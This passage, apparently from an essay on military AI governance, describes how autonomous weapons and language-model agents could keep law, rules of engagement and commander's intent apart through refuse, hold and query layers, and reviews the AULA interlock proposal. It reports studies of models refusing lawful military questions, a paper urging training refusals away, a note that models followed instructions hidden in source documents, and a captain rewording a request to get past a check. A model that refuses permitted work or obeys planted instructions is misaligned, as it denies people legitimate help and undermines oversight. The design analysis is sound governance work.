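A system can also query an order, which means telling the commander what seems wrong and asking whether the order stands. In the bridge case, the agent would point out that tonight's convoy is due to cross and ask whether the colonel still wants the bridge destroyed. A hold might require approval from the task force commander, but the colonel can answer this question himself. If he says yes, the agent should go ahead, provided the order is lawful and within the ROE.

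Thompson denied Jones the brigade's light armoured vehicles for the attack on Goose Green because he assumed they couldn't cross the boggy ground. He was wrong, and told Rickard he regretted not asking one of the troop leaders. Jones, as far as Thompson remembered, had no reaction to the decision. A question from either man might have exposed the mistake before the attack. If Jones had refused to attack without the vehicles, he would have turned a factual error into a dispute about command.

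Queries take time too, and a colonel who gets thirty a night will start approving them without reading them. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest several ways to limit when a machine questions a command, including a fixed list of situations, a threshold that triggers closer checks, and learning from experience which commands deserve scrutiny. Learning seems risky here because the purpose changes with each operation, and a pattern from the last one could be wrong for the next. A simple threshold would be to query an order only if it would destroy or block something the commander's intent names and the damage would be hard to undo.

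While it waits for the colonel's answer, the agent can draft the demolition order and put its question at the top, since a draft harms nobody. If he doesn't answer and the order can't wait, the agent should normally pass it on with the concern attached, because a clear order is usually better evidence of what he wants than a machine's reading of his intent.

An autonomous weapon without a radio link can't get clarification from its commander. Suppose the drone has permission to strike the launcher beside the warehouse, loses contact, and then finds the launcher on the convoy bridge, where a strike could set off its rockets and bring the bridge down. The colonel never considered that situation when he gave the order. Breaking off seems the safer default because it avoids using force in a situation he hasn't thought about, although the launcher may fire on the road an hour later. If he would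 rather lose the bridge than let the launcher escape, he needs to say so before the drone takes off.

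## Keeping law and policy apart inside one system

A system that enforces the law, the ROE and the commander's intent together has to treat each differently. It should refuse to attack the launcher's crew if they surrender, hold the launcher strike until the task force commander lifts the ban on civilian harm, and query the order to blow up the convoy bridge. It can do this only if it has a record of where each rule came from. People can easily lose that information when they copy rules from treaties, orders and cards into software.

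### Storing policy as law

Suppose a programmer files the mission's ban under "law" because it came from an annex that lawyers had approved. The targeting software then marks the launcher strike "unlawful". The task force commander later lifts the ban for this launcher, but the staff leave the legal file unchanged because a commander can't change the law. To carry out the authorised attack, the colonel must now override a legal warning, and the log will show that he ordered an "unlawful" strike, as if he had committed a war crime.

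Officers who see many such warnings will probably stop reading them. If the software shows 50 "unlawful" warnings in a week and 48 of them concern ROE, those 48 are mislabelled and look just like the two correct ones. There seems to be no published study of how officers react to false legal warnings. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the nearest evidence, a more general warning in an Australian report on groups of AI agents that people who review too many requests may approve them by reflex.

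Labelling each rule with its source would help. The warning could then show that the strike is outside the ROE and that the task force commander imposed the limit. Johns and colleagues labelled their test questions similarly. They based each question on a single document about the law of war, ROE or military ethics and recorded which one, so that nobody could justify an answer by mixing authorities.

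Labelling a rule only as "law" or "policy" is too coarse, though. Vestner treats doctrine, plans, ROE and orders as separate instruments for governing military AI, and suggests that doctrine could forbid armed forces to delegate certain functions to machines. Such a ban would be policy, but a task force commander couldn't lift it. The label therefore has to include the authority that issued the rule.

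Some rules also combine law and policy and need to be split. McChrystal's directive went further than the law in protecting mosques. A lawyer could enter the legal protection and the directive's added protection as separate rules, so that the software refused an attack on an ordinary mosque but put on hold an attack on a mosque that the Taliban used as a headquarters. Splitting rules takes time, and lawyers from different states would disagree about which parts are law. Britain would class the duty to choose the less harmful of two similar targets as law, but the United States might not, so a coalition couldn't simply share one labelled list.

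Labels can go out of date as well. The Pentagon had 90 days from June 2026 to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but *Law at the Speed of AI* found no public evidence by November that it had done so. A developer outside the Pentagon who had entered the 2023 directive as a rule would not know whether it was still current.

### Storing law as policy

The opposite mistake, storing a legal rule as policy, is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer finds the rule against attacking people who have surrendered in line 14 of the ROE and stores it only as part of that list. A month later headquarters issues a new list. The drafter has left out line 14, following the American advice that ROE shouldn't restate the law without a particular reason. Messages in the Sanremo format contain every rule in force, so the software replaces the old list with the new one. Nobody has broken a procedure,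 but the software no longer has a rule against attacking people who have surrendered.

A legal limit can also disappear while it is still in the file. Solanki and colleagues keep ROE, workflow rules and limits on equipment in one store. When a command arrives, their program gives the language model only the three rules that best match it. They describe the search as matching meaning, but both of its measures compare wording. One of them is Jaccard similarity:

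similarity = number of words in both texts ÷ number of different words in the two texts together

A hypothetical order to "send a drone to the east gate and attack the crew" has six words once the small ones are left out (send, drone, east, gate, attack and crew). The rule "send a drone to the east gate if its camera fails" also has six. The two share four words out of eight different ones, so the rule scores 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The rule "never fire on anyone who surrenders" shares no words with the order and scores zero. The other measure, which looks for similar sequences of text, might raise that score a little, but three rules about gates and drones could easily outscore the surrender rule and keep it out of the model's instructions.

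Designers can prevent both failures by keeping legal rules in a separate store that the program always consults and that no ROE message can alter. After every ROE update, testers should also run a fixed set of situations, such as a crew coming out with their hands up, and confirm that the system still refuses.

Locking the legal store makes mistakes in it harder to correct. If lawyers discover during an operation that a rule in the store misidentifies protected vehicles, they need a fast way to fix it, and an impatient commander could press them to make other changes the same way. A government might also be tempted to put a favourite policy in the locked store to make it harder for its successors to remove. Legal rules therefore need named authors and version numbers too.

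### Rules that a model learned in training

A language-model agent may refuse the launcher order without consulting any written rule, because developers train commercial models to avoid helping with violence. The resulting tendency has no source, version or expiry date. It is spread across billions of numerical weights, so nobody can delete the part about one watchman and keep the part about prisoners.

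Johns and colleagues saw signs of this in their tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control status, which governs when air defence crews may fire. The researchers concluded that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" had set off the models' violence filters, which overrode the ROE. Qwen 3 Next 80B declined questions about neutrality, perhaps because they mentioned borders and sovereignty. These explanations come from reading the outputs, and refusals were rare.

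*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) found far more refusals. It tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions a soldier could legitimately ask, developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. One model flatly refused 98.2 percent of them. The share of evasive answers ranged from 0 to 21.3 percent across models. Johns and colleagues had screened their questions for violence, which may explain part of the difference.

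The paper argues for training closed military models further until they refuse nothing. That would stop them from blocking lawful work, but it treats every refusal as a fault. If a model has learned to avoid violence in general, training it to discuss explosives may also remove its reluctance to help shoot prisoners.

An armed force could instead retrain its model whenever the ROE changed, but this would be slow and might alter other behaviour. Retraining could also reopen the legal review that states carry out before using a new weapon, because it would change the model the lawyers had reviewed. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is no longer enough for models that change afterwards. If the ROE are kept in a separate file, the lawyers can review a new rule without reviewing the model again.

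Civilian engineers have tried this separation with traffic rules. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes RoTRA, a module outside the car's driving software. The car sends RoTRA its situation and intentions, and RoTRA returns recommended actions, each labelled with its status. The rules come from the UK Highway Code, which uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice. Most of the code's rules don't apply in an emergency but a few still do, much as self-defence sets aside a mission's added limits but not the law.

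The separation also lets testers check that the rules are right before they check that the car follows them, which is useful because a system can follow a bad rule perfectly. Solanki and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires a drone to confirm that a vehicle "is a friendly asset" before engaging it. Software that applied this policy literally would attack only friendly vehicles, which is presumably the opposite of what they meant.

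Some evidence suggests that a separate layer works with language models. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports two studies from Flinders University in Australia, in which researchers put fixed software between government users and a model. The software limited which sources the model could rely on, required citations, and declined risky questions or passed them to a person. In one study, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino scored about 12,600 answers from four leading models, and every model did better with the software. They moved the software from South Australia's rules to Victoria's by changing a configuration file. In the other study, which covered ten models, the software narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. Every model's refusals also became more accurate.

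But these studies concerned single answers to questions about public services, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino excluded agents from their recommendations. The ten-model study did not test what happened when a rule expired or a policy changed, which matters most for ROE. It also found that models were more likely to follow instructions hidden in the listed sources when the software presented every source as authoritative. An integrity check and one extra field in the response fixed the affected cases.

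A separate checker can't make a model act if it refuses. The colonel might get approval from everyone with authority and still have an agent that won't draft the order. The checker may also depend on the model for its facts. If the agent summarises the drone's video as "no civilians present", the checker will approve the strike even if the video shows civilians.

Training is probably better suited to the law than to policy, because no commander will ever need to withdraw the ban on shooting prisoners. A designer could train the model to refuse manifestly unlawful orders as a backup to the checker, and leave anything that commanders can change out of the training.

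### One message for every refusal

If the drone reports only "refused", the colonel doesn't know whom to call. He might wake the task force commander about a problem that needs a lawyer, or reword the order until the drone accepts it. Researchers have a similar difficulty. Johns and colleagues counted any output that didn't match one of three allowed answers as a refusal, so a model that garbled its reply was counted the same way as one that objected.

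The refusal message should identify the rule and who issued it, list the facts behind the decision and how old they are, and name who can change the result. It should also list every limit that the order breaches. The Sanremo checklist stops at the first failure, so an officer could spend an hour getting an ROE waiver before learning that the strike was unlawful anyway. The reason given should come from the checker's log, because a language model may offer a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the refusal.

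Detailed reasons for a refusal can cause problems. ROE are often secret, and an allied officer may not have clearance to read the rule that blocked his request. The system could then give him only the name of the office to contact. A reason also shows people how to get around the check. If the message mentions one civilian in the warehouse, a tired captain might delete the civilian from the description and try again. The system should keep the earlier request and show the approver what has changed.

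### Outdated rules on disconnected systems

A drone that loses its radio link keeps the rules it had at the time. If the commander then loosens a rule, the drone will pass up attacks it is now allowed to make, and if the commander tightens one, it may make an attack he has just forbidden.

Expiry times reduce the danger, particularly if permissions expire and restrictions don't, because a drone with old rules will then tend to do too little. If a 12-hour permission starts at 06:00 and the commander cancels it at 14:00, a drone out of contact can still use it for another four hours. If headquarters instead issued two-hour permissions and renewed them over the link, a drone could use a cancelled permission for at most two hours. But a drone that lost contact at 06:05 would lose its permission at 08:00, perhaps with the launcher in view. Short periods make sense if a truce may begin that day,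 and longer ones if the enemy is jamming radios.

Legal rules must stay in force however long the drone is out of contact. Authority to fire in self-defence shouldn't expire either if soldiers are relying on the drone for protection.

Even with up-to-date permission, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful. This duty continues when a drone loses radio contact. If the drone can't detect that a civilian convoy has stopped beside its target, its commander has to send it somewhere civilians are unlikely to appear, or keep the mission short.

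### A layered design

A layered design combines these remedies and stores each rule with its source, issuing authority, version and expiry. The table shows four invented entries for the launcher mission. The third is the exception the task force commander would add if he approved the strike.

| Rule | Source | Who can change it | Version | Expiry | If an order breaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
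| Do not attack anyone who has surrendered | Law: Hague Regulations, article 23(c) | States; the defence ministry's lawyers maintain the entry | 4 | None | Refuse |
| No attack with foreseeable civilian harm | ROE annex | Task force commander or a superior | 2 | None, until somebody lifts it | Hold for the task force commander |
| Exception for this launcher | ROE message | Task force commander or a superior | 1 | 06:00 | The ban above applies again after expiry |
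| Keep the road open for relief convoys | Commander's intent | Colonel | 3 | When the colonel replaces it | Query to the colonel |

When an order arrives, the system works through the layers in this sequence:

1. It checks the order against the law. If the order is clearly unlawful, it refuses. If there is serious doubt, it holds the order for a legal adviser.
2. It checks whether the rules on self-defence apply, in which case it sets aside the mission's added limits.
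3. Otherwise, it checks the order against the ROE. If the order breaches them, it asks the authority that issued the rule for approval.
4. It compares the order with the commander's intent and queries any serious conflict.
5. It checks again immediately before the attack, in case the facts or the rules have changed.

The final answer is the strictest result from any layer:

result = strictest of (law, ROE, intent), where refuse > hold > query > proceed

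The legal check comes first so that nobody wastes time asking for approval that no commander can give. When the legality of an action is in doubt, the system can send the legal question to the adviser and the ROE question to the task force commander at the same time. On an autonomous weapon without a radio link, a hold or a query has the same effect as a refusal.

Ranking the rules isn't technically difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that access-control languages such as XACML and Cedar can already make a denial override a permission. But these languages apply only the rules currently in force. After a strike, an investigator needs to know which rule applied at the time and which version the drone had, so the log must record both.

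The design also makes labelling errors more serious. If someone puts the mission's ban in the legal layer by mistake, the system will refuse the launcher strike without asking the one person who could allow it. If someone labels a legal rule as ROE, the system will ask a commander to waive the law, and he might agree.

### Five cases and four designs

Five invented cases show how four designs differ. Three of the designs each check one layer and can only proceed or refuse, and the fourth is the layered design.

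1. **Outside the ROE but lawful.** The colonel orders the original strike on the launcher beside the warehouse.
2. **Within the ROE but unlawful.** The launcher's crew comes out with their hands up, and a captain orders the drone to fire. The software's copy of the ROE declares the enemy army hostile but omits the exception for people who surrender.
3. **Within both but against the intent.** The colonel orders engineers to destroy the bridge that the convoys need.
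4. **An outdated threshold.** On another mission, the civilian casualty threshold is 0 at 06:00, so any strike with an expected civilian death needs approval from above the colonel. Headquarters raises it to 5 at 14:00, but the system still has the 06:00 version. At 15:00 the colonel orders a strike on an enemy command post, with three civilian deaths expected.
5. **Defensive fire.** The launcher's crew wakes up and aims at the colonel's base while the watchman is still in the warehouse.

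The example assumes that the facts are right, that every check works and that the force is American. A legal adviser, rather than any system, has assessed proportionality. The adviser judged that the watchman's death would not be excessive given the attacks on the supply road or, in the fifth case, the lives on the base. The adviser also judged that three deaths would not be excessive for a command post about to direct a major assault. Nobody expects the bridge demolition to harm civilians. The colonel has said that the road matters more than the townspeople's goodwill, and nothing in his intent counts against striking the command post.

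| Case | Law only | ROE only | Intent only | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launcher strike | Proceed | Refuse | Proceed | Hold for the task force commander |
| 2. Surrendering crew | Refuse | Proceed | Proceed | Refuse |
| 3. Convoy bridge | Proceed | Proceed | Refuse | Query to the colonel |
| 4. Threshold raised at 14:00 | Proceed | Refuse | Proceed | Hold, and report that the rule dates from 06:00 |
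| 5. Defensive fire | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed and alert the task force commander |

The worst mistake is in the second case, where a system that checks only ROE and one that checks only intent would both shoot people who had surrendered. The colonel's short statement about a road and a town doesn't mention prisoners, so the intent check finds no conflict.

In the fourth case, the layered design is too strict. The current rule lets the colonel approve the strike himself, but the system compares the three expected deaths with the old threshold of zero. If the system has a link, it reports the age of its rule, which should lead somebody to send the 14:00 version so that the strike can go ahead. If it is a drone out of contact, it won't attack, and the command post could still direct its assault. The law-only system gives the right answer only because it ignores the threshold.

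The same failure is more dangerous if headquarters lowers the threshold from 5 to 0. The law-only system would still attack, and so would the ROE-only system, because its old version of the rules allows five deaths. The layered system would also attack if the colonel's authority to approve up to five deaths ran until 18:00, but it would hold the order if that authority had already expired at 12:00.

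All four designs return fire in the fifth case, but the ROE-only system does so only if someone has loaded the self-defence rules as well as the mission's ban.

The results also depend on the legal adviser's judgment. If he had judged the watchman's death excessive, the law-only and layered systems would both refuse the first strike, and the task force commander's approval would make no difference. Real systems would also misjudge facts and intent, so the table compares the logic of the designs and does not measure how often each would be right.

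### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a paper from November 2026, describes a proposal with many of the same features, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It deals mainly with commercial software, such as an AI agent that makes payments for a bank, but a section on defence applies it to military systems. It would work roughly like this:

1. The armed forces register the system, so that an identifiable legal person answers for it.
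2. Officers turn the ROE, the commander's intent and the mission plan into legal instruments, which a legal officer reviews. A planner writes the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and adds coded clauses to it. Each clause states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires.
3. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically, and the record names that officer as the person who set its limits.
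4. A central service called the control plane sends the clauses to a checker on the device, the "legal interlock".
5. The interlock tests each action before it happens. It can allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to the control plane.

The interlock records which clause and version it applied, so an investigator could tell whether the ROE or the mission plan had stopped an attack. "Deny" and "escalate" roughly match refuse and hold, but the proposal allows either response to an attack outside the ROE. It acknowledges that when several instruments interact, the outcome depends on how much weight the drafters give each. A staff that wanted the launcher ban to produce a hold would have to write it that way. AULA could therefore support a layered design, but it doesn't guarantee one.

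AULA also limits what a machine can learn from past approvals. A learning component could study the commander's decisions and then deny an action, escalate it or require further approval, but it could never turn a denial into permission. If the commander kept approving launcher strikes, the component could propose a permanent change to the clause, but he would have to approve the change. The system therefore could not treat his past approvals as approval for a new strike.

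AULA's answer to overworked approvers is less convincing for combat. If too many requests arrive, it reduces what the system may do or requires a second approver. Although a sudden surge of requests at a bank may well mean that something has gone wrong, in a battle it may mean that soldiers are under attack and need help quickly.

#### Offline operation, expiry and revocation

Between contacts with the control plane, the interlock works from a snapshot of the clauses and legal status it last received. The snapshot is valid only within limits the officers set in advance, such as an area, a period and certain classes of target. When the system reaches one of those limits, its authority narrows, pauses or ends without a message from anyone. A "call-home clause" can also require the system to make contact at set intervals, and it loses authority if it is late by more than a permitted margin.

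The paper's example is a fictional rescue drone in the Alps or similar mountains, where the link is likely to drop. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone and block any manoeuvre outside the plan. Two more run on the control plane, which applies them to the drone's records after it reconnects. A late check may be acceptable for a search flight, but for an armed drone it could only detect an unlawful attack after it had happened, so every limit on force would need to be on the chip.

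A commander can revoke the mission's authority at any time. The revocation works as a hardware stop if the device has a link. Without one, the revocation is delayed, and the device may continue until its snapshot expires. In the fourth case above, an AULA drone with the 06:00 snapshot would therefore still apply a threshold of zero at 15:00. If headquarters had lowered the threshold, the drone could keep using the old, looser one until it reached one of its limits.

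A drone out of contact also couldn't receive the separate approvals that AULA can require for certain attacks, so officers would have to rule out those attacks or find a way to approve them before launch.

#### Keeping up with the law

A "legal context clause" is meant to keep the legal rules current. It lists the jurisdictions and types of activity that concern the system, and refers to the relevant legislation, regulations and court decisions. The control plane normally looks up the versions in force at the time of the action. Australia, New Zealand and the United States publish some of their law through interfaces that software can use to retrieve it. Singapore has no such interface, so the control plane would use the published text. Even these interfaces may not show an amendment until after it has taken effect.

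The interlock can automatically apply any provision that has been written as code. For other provisions, a designated evaluator (a person or a language model) compares the action with the text, or the system escalates the question. Most existing projects to turn law into code cover areas such as tax and eligibility for benefits, where the rules are fairly mechanical.

This fits the law of armed conflict poorly. Customary law has no official text for a program to download, and retrieving the article on proportionality doesn't help a drone determine whether a watchman's death would be excessive. The paper accepts this and leaves judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. It says an evaluator may only inform them. For a military system, the clause would be most useful for recording which treaties bind the state and which version of its weapons law applied.

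AULA also separates law from policy less firmly than the layered design does. Its legal context clause is part of an instrument the parties write, and they may choose an older version of a law. That can make sense in a commercial contract, but a commander who approves a mission plan shouldn't be able to choose which version of the law of armed conflict the drone follows, or to leave the clause out. An armed force that adopted AULA would need to prevent the officers who sign mission plans from changing or omitting the legal rules.

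#### The state of the evidence

AULA remains a proposal, and its designers list empirical validation as an open question. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm AI agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, but they have not yet published results or reported how much delay the interlock adds to each action. They also say the design still needs a formal specification and a threat model, including for cases where the interlock can't reach the control plane. Most of them work for Nooriam, an Australian company that has applied for patents on the architecture.

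The Flinders studies support the general idea of keeping rules outside the model, but the ten-model study used a single snapshot of its sources. A useful military test would raise and lower the civilian casualty threshold while a simulated drone was out of contact, then count the attacks the drone wrongly made and wrongly abandoned.
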